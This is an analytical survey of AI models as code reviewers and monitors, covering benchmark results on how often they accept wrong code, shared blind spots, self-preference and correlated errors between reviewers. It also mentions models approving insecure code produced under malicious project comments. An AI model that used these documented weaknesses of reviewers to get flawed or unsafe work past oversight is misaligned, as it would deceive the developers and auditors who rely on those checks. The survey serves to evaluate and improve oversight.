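An AI reviewer, unlike a scanner or a harm test, can look for problems that nobody specified in advance, so its coverage could be very wide. The best evidence on the share of problems it catches comes from program code, because tests can show whether the reviewer was right.

### What a reviewer gets and returns

Developers usually propose a change to a project as a *pull request*, which combines the altered lines with a title and a description. Someone reviews it before it becomes part of the project. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a typical AI version of this review in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. A language model receives the pull request and works in a container that holds the project as it was before the change, including its history. The model can search files and run code, and it finishes by listing problems, most serious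 first.

AI reviewers mostly read artifacts rather than run code. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer in the study, ran code in 9.7% of its steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Some reviews failed because the model relied on a misleading description or code comment.

People rarely see every potential problem an AI reviewer detects. The standard prompt in Yang and colleagues' review tool encourages the model to report only important findings. Some systems also have a model recheck each finding and drop any it no longer considers real. A busy team may then read only the first few findings. Other AI reviewers return only an accept or reject verdict, which software can act on without involving a person.

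Reviewers do much better when they know what the code should do. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small model that saw only the altered lines accepted all nine changes that left out required behaviour. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models could compare each change with the official fix, which an auditor of new software would not have. Those models reached the right verdict 80% to 87% of the time, even with a single reading.

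### Ten reviewers on BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta tested reviewers without that help. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 programming requests, based on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request comes from a stretch of history in which the developers changed both the code and its tests, and a model wrote the request from those tests. An agent works through the 20 requests in order, each in a fresh conversation, building on the code it left after the previous request.

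Hidden tests check the code after every request. The code must pass both the developers' new tests and the tests for whatever worked before. The agent never learns the result. Ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests. A chain counts as completed if the final code passes every test.

For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. Each review ran in a fresh container, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool use. Reviewers could write and run their own tests but did not have the hidden tests. They could accept, reject or abstain.

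| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
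| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

(A review without a verdict counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection.)

Seven of the models accepted nearly everything. The three GPT models caught more of the wrong code, but they rejected correct code almost as often. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time.

If 86 of 1,000 submissions were wrong, the failure rate in the benchmark's own chains, Opus 5.5 would reject 20 of the wrong submissions and 71 correct ones at these error rates. That would reduce the share of wrong code among accepted submissions from 8.6% to 7.3%. GPT-6 Astra would reject 585 submissions, and 8.4% of those it accepted would be wrong.

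The reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in at least 94% of reviews, so a lack of testing doesn't explain these results. But even Opus 5.5's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs. The wrong implementations had probably already passed similar tests, since the agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the failures followed a clean test run.

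Many failures also involved something the request didn't mention. In one project, request 8 asked for three *decorators*, labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. Request 9 asked for a way to combine them. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the decorators, tested the combination and submitted its work, but two no longer worked on their own. A reviewer comparing the new code only with request 9 would find nothing wrong. Damage to existing behaviour accounted for 44% of the first failures in a chain.

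Hidden tests can be wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 90 changes that tests had labelled correct or wrong, and reversed 11 of the labels. In BOBA-Bench, an AI judge attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to tests that were stricter than the request or in conflict with it. But even if a sixth of the "wrong" implementations were acceptable and Opus 5.5 accepted all of those, its recall would rise only from 23% to 28%.

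The experiment covers only requests that the author got wrong at least once, so reviewers might do better on easier work. But half of the projects started with at most 424 lines of code, which should make them easier to review than most commercial software.

### What a missed mistake costs

Requests built on an unnoticed mistake fail about twice as often, partly because the code beneath them is broken and partly because hard requests tend to follow one another. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests on the developers' correct code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of requests that followed an unnoticed mistake, but 5.6% of the same requests on correct code. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 28.5% and 13.5%. The gap for Fable 5 was smaller and could be due to chance. Agents seldom repaired the damage later; depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of failed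 tests ever passed again.

An accurate warning helps even if it gives no details. In a further experiment, an agent that failed a request was told only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a passing test broke. When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 46% of its mistakes in one round, compared with 30% without the names.

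These warnings came from the hidden tests, so they were far more reliable than an AI reviewer's would be. Cuadron and Gupta also tested the effect of false alarms by sending the message after some correct submissions, using two models and 100 chains. False alarms after one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but false alarms after half of them eliminated most of the gain. GPT-6 Astra rejects more than half of correct submissions. Opus 5.5's rejections would probably be worth acting on because it would reject few correct submissions, but it would catch less than a quarter of the mistakes.

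### Real findings lost in filtering

A reviewer can also find a flaw and then dismiss it. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured this on a production codebase whose vulnerabilities were not public. A pattern scan selected about 150 files, which an agent investigated for flaws. The same model then re-examined each reported flaw in a separate session. It was told to trace the input through the code, look for protections and construct a concrete attack, and that the report was probably a false alarm if it couldn't. It had to decide without running anything.

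The researchers kept the reports that 12 models, each run twice, had explicitly rejected. There were 1,232 of these, covering both security flaws and ordinary bugs. A later review judged 680 to be real, 541 false and 11 uncertain, so more than half of the rejections were mistakes. The review used a model from a different family, and any flaw not already on the confirmed list also needed a working demonstration.

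The loss was smaller than this suggests, because a model often rejected one report of a flaw and kept another of the same flaw. With each flaw counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, so the filter's recall was about 90%. Recall ranged from 77% for a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The filter loses some real flaws on top of those the reviewer never noticed. If the reviewer notices 60% of the flaws and the filter keeps 90% of those, a person sees 54% of all the flaws. If the filter keeps 77%, the person sees 46%. Filtering is still useful because it removed 541 false reports that someone would otherwise have had to read. An auditor can limit the loss by saving the rejected reports and checking a random sample, or by trying an attack wherever a real flaw would be serious.

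AI reviewers also catch more problems when asked to rank their findings instead of suppressing them. Yang and colleagues told reviewers to list more problems and then sort them by severity. Such prompts improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised costs by about 10%.

### Searching for a flaw and judging a change

Some models that did badly on BOBA-Bench did well in Yang and colleagues' study. The study's public benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. A panel of three AI models checks whether any of the reviewer's first five findings matches the known bug.

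| Model | Known bug in first five findings (Yang and colleagues) | Wrong code accepted (Cuadron and Gupta) | Correct code rejected (Cuadron and Gupta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

Every change in CRBugBench contains a bug, and the benchmark does not penalize reviewers for wrong suspicions, so its score measures recall but not specificity. Opus 5 lists about six suspected bugs per change. In BOBA-Bench, by contrast, half of the code is correct and the reviewer must give a single verdict.

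The tasks also require different knowledge. A reviewer can report a flaw after finding one example and checking it against the code, but to accept a change it has to rule out every mistake, including violations of rules that appear nowhere in the code. Known types of security flaw are among the easier cases because a prompt can list them. Galea Curmi and Wilde's engineered prompt lists about 27, including SQL injection and missing authentication, but no general list could cover how a decorator in one particular project should behave.

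Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. In the open-source projects, 46% of bugs were visible there, compared with only 23% in two large private codebases, where detection fell by up to 25.5%.

Models miss many flaws even when they search for them. Over two runs, the best configuration in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study found 160 of the 265 security flaws that at least one configuration found. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones, even with a method that has the model reflect on its first attempt.

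Making a reviewer stricter doesn't by itself close the gap. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often misjudge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* reports that giving reviewers organised but unchecked evidence led them to catch more defects but also to reject more correct changes.

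An auditor can turn part of the judgement into a search by asking an AI reviewer narrower questions. A reviewer asked "Is this change safe?" about a medical records system can easily just say yes. If the auditor instead asks "Which pages can amend a patient's record, and which permission does each one check?", a person can verify the answer. Breaking the task up like this helped AI judges find omissions in clinical notes, and it seems worth trying on code.

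### The case for replacing human reviewers

Even a weak AI reviewer could be better than a tired human one. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over mandatory review for most changes. Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. Monperrus thinks agents can do all four faster and more cheaply than developers, who at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review.

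Monperrus argues that having people review AI-written code is unworkable. The code arrives faster than anyone can read it, and reviewers approve it without close scrutiny because it looks plausible and passes its tests. Monperrus proposes that agents approve routine changes and people decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

The criticism of human review has some support. Monperrus cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, based on reviews at Microsoft, with a title that begins "Code reviews do not find bugs". There is less evidence that agents do better. Monperrus's essay contains no new experiment and relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems rather than whether they can review code. BOBA-Bench is closer to Monperrus's proposal that an agent approve finished work, and most of the models it tested approved nearly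 everything.

Monperrus concedes that a model may silently approve code when a person would admit to being unsure, and suggests training reviewers to abstain. The BOBA-Bench reviewers could already abstain, but the published rates imply that the Claude and GPT models almost never did. Agent reviews can also vary between runs, although Monperrus calls them deterministic. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each configuration twice, only 35% to 83% of the security flaws found in either run appeared in both. Monperrus also suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, which helps only if they fail on different cases.

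Few studies compare AI reviewers directly with people. Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench, Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. But the human figure is 50% by design, because the researchers took half of the bugs from human review comments and the other half from later repairs of bugs that reviewers had missed.

Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a strong reason to use it. But it missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught, so a team that dropped human review might lose about a fifth of what its reviewers now find. The benchmark doesn't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

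People and models also tend to notice different things. In the same data, people were relatively good at spotting code that would be hard to maintain and relatively poor at spotting severe bugs. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Three AI reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. These figures measure agreement with people, so a model got no credit for finding other real problems. But the AI reviewers commented far more often on formatting, while people more often asked what was missing, outdated or untrue, and those are the problems likely to make a document cause harm later.

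Developers also seem to value AI reviews less than human ones. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), they adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. Adoption is a rough measure of quality, since people may ignore good advice from a tool they distrust.

The combined figure of 82.1% assumes that people who read the AI's review first would still catch everything they catch now. A controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt this. The AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention, and they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and didn't save any time.

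## Whether AI reviewers share the generator's blind spots

Coding agents often review their own changes before anyone else sees them. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it can miss a fault for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

A *shared blind spot* is a type of fault that the generator tends to make and the reviewer tends to miss. For example, the redirect check that GPT-4o often presented as secure may let `https://example.com@evil.com` through. A model that doesn't know how browsers treat the @ sign will write the faulty check and then find nothing wrong with it. Two different models can share a blind spot if both lack the same knowledge.

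A model might also know the rule but judge its own work more leniently than others' work, a tendency researchers call *self-preference*. Or the reviewer might still be in the conversation where it wrote the check and explained why the check was secure. That explanation might lead it to approve code that it would reject in a fresh session.

An auditor can change the session, the model or the evidence. An *outside reference* is evidence that the generator didn't supply, such as official documentation or a test from a past security fix. In principle, these changes should have the following effects:

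| Reason for the miss | Fresh session | Different model | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gap in knowledge | No help | Helps if that model has the knowledge | Helps if it covers the fault |
| Leniency towards own work | Helps only if the model doesn't favour its own style | Should help | Leaves less to judgement |
| Anchoring on the conversation | Should help | Helps if that model doesn't see the conversation | May help |

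### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer misses a share *m*₁ of all faults and another misses *m*₂. For each reviewer, give every fault a score of 1 if the reviewer misses it and 0 if not. The correlation between the two sets of scores, *r*, is their error correlation. Independent reviewers would both miss a share *m*₁*m*₂ of the faults. Correlation adds a second term, in which the square root is the product of the two standard deviations:

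$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two reviewers each miss 30% of harms, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then together they miss 9% when *r* is 0 and 19.5% (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21) when *r* is 0.5. The second reviewer catches 70% of what the first one missed when *r* is 0, but only 35% when *r* is 0.5 and none when *r* is 1.

The generator can take the place of the first reviewer in this formula. Suppose the generator gets 30% of tasks wrong, and the reviewer would also get 30% wrong if it did them itself. With an *r* of 0.5, the reviewer would make errors on 65% of the tasks the generator got wrong.

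A positive *r* doesn't prove that two reviewers share a blind spot, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and every reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Two reviewers who fail independently within each half, even two people with nothing in common, would both miss 13% of all faults, which gives an *r* of 0.19.

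### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On a multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

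Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but accuracy mattered at least as much on the first leaderboard. There, sharing a company was associated with 2 more percentage points of agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, used a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and takes the models' probabilities into account. It also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, according to Kim and colleagues' summary.

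The 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It is not a correlation (*r*) of 0.6, and it doesn't show how often the models go wrong together. Random choice is also a low baseline, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and would be to people too. The finding still matters for review, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it as correct.

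*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, autumn 2026) measured how strongly AI judges' errors correlate when they choose the better of two responses, using human-checked labels as the correct answers. Among the six most advanced judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so taking the second judge from another company made no visible difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, the average was 0.56. By the usual formula, *n* judges with average correlation *r* provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, so those three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

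When an advanced judge was paired with a small open-weight model, which anyone can download, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, at about 66% against 92%. At these averages, two advanced judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with about 3.6% for an advanced judge and a small one. But the mixed pair would disagree on 35% of cases, compared with 6% for the advanced pair. Someone would have to settle all of those disagreements, so a weak second reviewer may create a lot of work even though it is cheap to run.

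The high correlations between accurate judges may partly reflect mistakes in the labels. Suppose three judges each err independently on 5% of cases, and 3% of the labels are wrong. The judges would then seem to err on about 8% of cases, with a correlation of 0.33, because when a label was wrong, all three would usually be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested for this effect in their small judges and found it minor, but wrong labels matter more for judges that make few real errors.

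*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Both kinds of judge scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria. Despite the difference in design, the language models usually made the same mistake when a classifier was confidently wrong. They gave the same answer as one classifier in 96% of these cases and as the other in 86.5%, compared with about half if the errors had been independent.

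Here too, "wrong" means that a judge disagreed with human raters. Most judges gave lower scores than the raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. In that case, the judges would agree with each other even though none of them lacked knowledge about the text.

For code, the evidence that different models make the same mistakes comes from *N-version programming*, in which several versions of a program run side by side and vote on each result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) combined 23 models with three programming languages. Failures were concentrated in a few kinds of bug that recurred in seemingly different programs. These results are about writing code, and a model may still recognise a fault in review that it tends to make itself, as Blain and Noiseux's models usually did.

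### A test that isolates shared blind spots

One can test whether a reviewer shares its model family's blind spots by comparing its recall on faults from that family with its recall on equally hard faults from other models. Each review should take place in a fresh session with the author hidden, to rule out anchoring and reduce leniency. The faults should be ones the models made naturally, because a planted fault may be one that the generator would never have made.

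Testing whether models miss more of their own faults requires comparing faults of similar difficulty. Suppose Claude catches 40% of the faults in Claude's code and 60% of those in GPT's. If GPT also catches 20 points fewer of Claude's faults than of its own, Claude's faults are probably harder to see. If GPT catches 60% of Claude's faults and 40% of its own, each model has particular trouble with its own family's faults.

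Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran this test on questions about medical images. Six small open-weight models answered the questions, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six, in a fresh session and without knowing whose they were. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was in general and for how convincing each model's errors were to the others. With those adjustments, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept 70% of its own at the low end and 90% at the high end.

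Most of these errors probably came from misreading the image in the same way twice, rather than from leniency. In a further experiment, the models answered the questions again without seeing the first answer, and they gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. Leniency can't explain those matches, because the models hadn't seen the answer they matched.

This is the clearest evidence for shared blind spots, but it may not carry over to code. A reviewer can check a short answer about an image only by solving the same problem again, while a code reviewer can run the program, read the documentation or try an attack. Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment has a suitable design for testing whether models share blind spots in code, since ten models judged code by all ten without knowing which model wrote it, but acceptance rates averaged over authors can't show whether they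 do.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on maths, logic and general knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. The paper measures a reviewer's value as the share of correct answers among those the reviewer accepts, minus the share among all answers. Reviewers from another family added the most by this measure, and models reviewing themselves added the least.

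One reason may be that newer models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Self-checking removes the faults a model can recognise, so those left are mostly ones it would miss again. The same is true when an agent tests its code before submitting it, so a second review by the same model can add little even if the model isn't lenient.

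### Leniency or anchoring?

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The project's tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Ratings from a new session scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches.

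The model's apparent leniency arose when the conversation itself made the code look like the model's own earlier output. Even then, the bias was much weaker, and often absent, if another model had written the code. Telling a model in a new session that it had written the code barely changed its ratings, which usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. Reviewing code in a new session therefore removes most of the bias.

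The effect can also lead models to approve dangerous code. One experiment used insecure code that models had written because of malicious comments in a project. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Giving a model more room to reason didn't reliably help.

But the score of 0.99 is weak evidence that reviews in new sessions are reliable, because the models wrote each patch in one go without running it, so many of the faults may have been easy to spot. The reviewers on BOBA-Bench also worked in new sessions, but the code they reviewed had usually been tested by its authors, and they were right only 53% of the time.

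A fresh session may not remove leniency if the model favours its own style. According to Khullar and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced models' preference for their own output to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and their own text is predictable to them. If so, removing the author's name would make little difference, because the preference comes from the text.

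Self-preference would do the most harm where a model's work isn't yet good enough. Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

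If a model chose its own chart over a better one by a person, it might be favouring its own work, or it might not know what makes a chart clear. That gap in knowledge would lead it to draw an unclear chart and also to miss why the person's chart is better. An auditor could test which explanation is right by showing the same charts to models that made neither. If they also preferred the AI chart, the cause would more likely be a taste or a gap in knowledge that the models share.

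### Does a different model find more?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. For every review, the model was given the same instructions and only the artifact, and Claude always reviewed in a fresh session. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%), which is significantly fewer statistically.

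Much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer in this test. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 artifacts that allow the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a different model wasn't enough on its own, since the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude.

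The mixed pair was also far from independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both (*r* ≈ 0.31). Independent reviewers with these scores would have found about 96 distinct errors between them, instead of 85.

According to Song's logs, Claude had planted the errors itself. Errors it could make on purpose are almost the opposite of blind spots, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally. The scoring program may also have missed some correct findings, because it looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, while most of the Claude reviews in the main run were in English. Song discloses these problems, and also that nobody can check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's raw output.

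The results differed by type of artifact. On code, Claude's fresh reviews had an F1 score of 41%, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. On tutorials, Claude scored 25% and GPT-5.4 scored 41%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but all six setups with an outside model beat all four with Claude on the tutorials. The outside models also raised false alarms. Some flagged features or tools of the Claude family as non-existent, presumably because their training data didn't cover them.

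Song's evidence for reviewing in a fresh session is weaker than Khullar and colleagues'. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 27.1% for one in the conversation that had produced the artifact, and chance could explain the gap. A second review in that same conversation scored significantly lower, at 21.7%. Starting a fresh session takes almost no extra effort, so it makes sense to use one anyway.

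Small experiments like this can give very different results from one run to the next. Song's three runs of the fresh Claude review found 56, 37 and 29 errors. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026), two review systems started with identical prompts, but one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 trials and the other in 20. The 24 trials were three runs on each of eight cases. Once Kwon accounted for this grouping, none of the differences between review systems was statistically significant.

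*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring faults instead of planted ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, each drafted solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running the code and returned a final program for each draft. Hidden tests checked the final programs.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
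|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own wrong drafts, so it doesn't seem blind to its own mistakes. It fixed only 30% of Claude's ten wrong drafts, but Claude fixed no more of them, so those problems were probably just harder. The only sign of a shared blind spot is that Claude fixed five more of GPT-5.5's drafts than GPT-5.5 did, which could equally mean that Claude is the better programmer.

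The harm from the wrong pairing is clearer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke 13 working programs and fixed three. Xiang and colleagues point out that their reviewers always had to return a complete program, which may have led them to rewrite correct code. An auditor can avoid this by asking reviewers only to list faults, though some of those will be false alarms.

Swapping the models' roles can also turn a gain into a loss in other kinds of task. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) studied maths problems on which a panel of answers from one model was closely split. Adding a verdict from a different model raised accuracy on these problems by 24 percentage points, while adding another verdict from the same model made no difference on average. When the two models' roles were reversed, the outside verdict lowered accuracy by 11 points. Before choosing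 a second reviewer, a team should therefore test what it catches and what it wrongly rejects in their own generator's work, rather than rely on the reviewer coming from a different company.

### Changing the evidence

Changing the reviewer doesn't help when code breaks a rule that none of the available models knows or has been told. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with code that broke domain-specific rules. At first, Claude reliably caught violations in code it had written, but only because the description in the code gave the rule away. With neutral descriptions, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. For a function that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, all five reviews criticized the sorting instead and declared the function correct. Detection by a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%.

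*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) measures the effect of new evidence separately from that of a new model. An agent proposes an action, and the system approves it only if two reviews both approve. The table shows how often the system approved unsafe proposals:

| | Second review uses the same data source | Second review uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
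| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source cut the rate by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model cut it by about 11. The experiment deliberately included faulty and outdated data, so changing the source helped more than it would have if the data were sound and the reasoning wrong. But reviewers of AI-made artifacts often have inadequate sources too. If two models check the painkiller leaflet against only the trial's abstract, both may accept the leaflet's claim about side effects and miss the cases of bleeding that a single model could find in the full paper.

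A narrower question can sometimes partly replace an outside reference. Jin and colleagues had a model produce a competing answer to its own and turn the difference between the two into a neutral question about the image. A fresh session of the same model answered that question without seeing either answer, and its observation determined whether the original answer was kept. The share of wrong answers accepted was about 15 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the original answer. For the redirect check, an auditor could ask the model which site a browser opens for `https://example.com@evil.com`, without mentioning the code. A model that gets this wrong has a gap in its knowledge, and the auditor can check the answer by typing the address into a browser.

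An outside reference can also be wrong. In the commit-gate experiment, when all the data sources had degraded, a different model with an independent source still approved 41% of the unsafe proposals. Similarly, a hospital gains little from checking its leaflet against a second website if the leaflet and the website both copied the dose from the same outdated guide.

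## Combining checks and estimating what they all missed

An auditor who combines several checks has to decide which to run, in what order, and how many must detect a problem to block a release. Some harms will still get past every check, and there are three common ways to estimate how many.

### Cheap checks first

Running the fastest check first leaves fewer cases for the slower ones. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way, using search rules derived from past security fixes. One rule, drawn from 13 flaws in different Python projects, looks for outside text that reaches an operating-system command without proper cleaning. A parser lists every place in a program where a rule might apply, and simple filters discard the clearly harmless ones. An AI agent examines each remaining place against that one rule, and a final stage tries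 to trigger the surviving flaws in a running program. Across 14 programs, the agents reported 2,933 findings, and the final stage obtained evidence from running code for 644 of them.

As with filtered AI reviews, the early stages can lose real flaws. Of 21 flaws that became public later, only 5 had reached the AI agents, so even perfect agents could have caught at most 24% of them. Here too, checking a random sample of the discarded cases would show how many real flaws are lost.

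Wu and colleagues also separate the flaws their system failed to trigger from those it couldn't test. A case that one check can't settle should go to the next check, or to a person, instead of counting as safe.

### One flag or two

When two checks examine the same artifact, a team can block the release if either one flags it or only if both do. Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-labelled Python samples show what each choice costs. Both CodeQL and Semgrep flagged 30% of the vulnerable samples, and 76% of the samples that both flagged were vulnerable. The other combined figures follow by arithmetic, so they are approximate:

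| What blocks a release | Vulnerable samples caught | Recall | Secure samples blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flag | 143 | 34% | 70 | 67% |
| Semgrep flag | 227 | 54% | 210 | 52% |
| Either flag | 244 | 58% | 240 | 50% |
| Both flags | 126 | 30% | 40 | 76% |

A team that already blocks code flagged by Semgrep would catch only 17 more vulnerable samples by also blocking code flagged by CodeQL, and would block 30 more secure ones. If the tools' misses were independent, CodeQL would have caught about 66 of the 194 vulnerable samples that Semgrep missed. Youden's J is between 0.22 and 0.24 for all four rules, so combining these tools mostly trades misses for false alarms.

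The better rule depends on how serious a missed flaw would be and how common flaws are. Blocking code when either check flags it, rather than only when both do, catches 118 more vulnerable samples but also blocks 200 more secure ones, which is fewer than two false alarms per extra flaw caught. If only 4% of the code were vulnerable instead of 39%, the same error rates would give about 26 false alarms per extra flaw. That many may still be acceptable for a page that takes payments, but probably not for an internal report.

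Blocking samples with two flags and sending those with one to a person would be a poor compromise here. About 37% of the samples with exactly one flag were vulnerable, compared with 30% of those with none, so a single flag does little to identify which samples a person should review. For code that could do serious harm, the samples without any flag also need a stronger check.

Voting among AI reviewers has the same weakness. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models judge code that describes computer chip circuits. For three of them, Mahmud also took a majority vote over five answers from the same model. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 percentage points, because all five answers agreed on at least 93% of the items. A majority vote of three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model.

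Repeating an open-ended search turns up more findings. Ten identical runs of Wu and colleagues' system produced 125 to 147 findings each and 243 different ones in total, only 56 of which appeared in every run. Someone then has to check which of the extra findings are real.

### Planting faults

An auditor can estimate an audit's recall by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. Dividing the number of natural faults found by that recall gives an estimate of the total:

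$$\text{natural faults in total} \approx \frac{\text{natural faults found}}{\text{share of planted faults found}}$$

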